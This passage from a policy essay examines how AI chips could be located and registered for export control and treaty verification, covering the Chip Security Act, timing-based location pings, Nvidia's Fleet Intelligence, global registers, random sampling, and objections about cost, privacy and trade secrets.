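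On balance, the reply is right about the present race between companies and states, but it is a weak reason to let the records of old chips be lost, because old chips would still matter under the treaties that would most need a count.

### Registers and location checks

The most advanced American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In mid-November 2026, Congress was considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The final text of the defence bill was due in December.

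One way to comply would be a "ping". A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from an AI chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km, so it is not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because a nearby chip with a poor connection would also reply late.

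A ping locates a chip now. It cannot recover where the chip was last year, and neither can any of the other proposals.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it could recover about chips sold earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Under negotiation | Location now, if an owner abroad resells or moves the chip legally |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Available, voluntary | An inventory of newer chips whose owners install it |
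| Global register of production and sales | Proposal | Past sales, if companies still have the files |
| Random checks of chips from factory to destruction | Proposal | Perhaps the present owner and location of many |
| Treaty register of data centres | Draft text | Whatever states declare |

The Chip Security Act would apply almost entirely to future transfers. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would require a location mechanism before anyone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2023 would not need one until its owner moved or sold it, and a smuggler would ignore the requirement. According to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), developers have already demonstrated timing-based checks on H100s, so the obstacle for some older chips is legal rather than technical.

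The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 also leaves on-site audits optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that they are one of about four options, that the Commerce Department has up to a year to choose between them, and that the bill specifies only "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The Supermicro case supports this, since the defendants allegedly used their advance warning to prepare the replicas.

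Fleet Intelligence is free software that owners can install to monitor their GPUs. Nvidia says it works on the H100's generation and later, which excludes the A100, but offers attestation only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It would help an honest company prepare a declaration, but would be no use for checking a dishonest one.

Registers could recover more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers report their production and sales to an international body, whose inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases. The draft treaty would give states 120 days to submit a register of their data centres and would then require 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking random samples of chips throughout their lives.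 It says existing chips would be a challenge, though inspectors might be able to verify many of them retroactively.

Inspectors can detect false entries in a large register by checking a small sample. If 2% of the entries in a register of a million chips were false, checking 150 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. But sampling the register cannot reveal chips that were never entered in it.

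#### Objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked. Foster wants the bill to pass, but the demonstrations on H100s make his account more plausible than the association's. Cost is a better objection to on-site inspection, which requires people to travel to each building, and to the draft treaty's demand that states move their chips into fewer places.

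The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. Chinese regulators have summoned Nvidia over its verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware, and a foreign customer could reasonably ask what else a chip that reports its location might report. Nvidia says its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, says the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that stops a chip working outside a set area. This addresses concerns about sabotage better than concerns about surveillance. However, a ping needs to reveal only a rough distance, which is much less than Fleet Intelligence collects from customers who volunteer.

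The main problem with registers is that they would reveal trade secrets. A full list of chips and buyers would show competitors how much each company can produce and who is about to expand. Nvidia could avoid most of this disclosure by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its list of serial numbers and first buyers, as a state could for its plutonium. The list could include even the A100s, which location software is unlikely to reach, but only if Nvidia makes the commitment while it still has the records.
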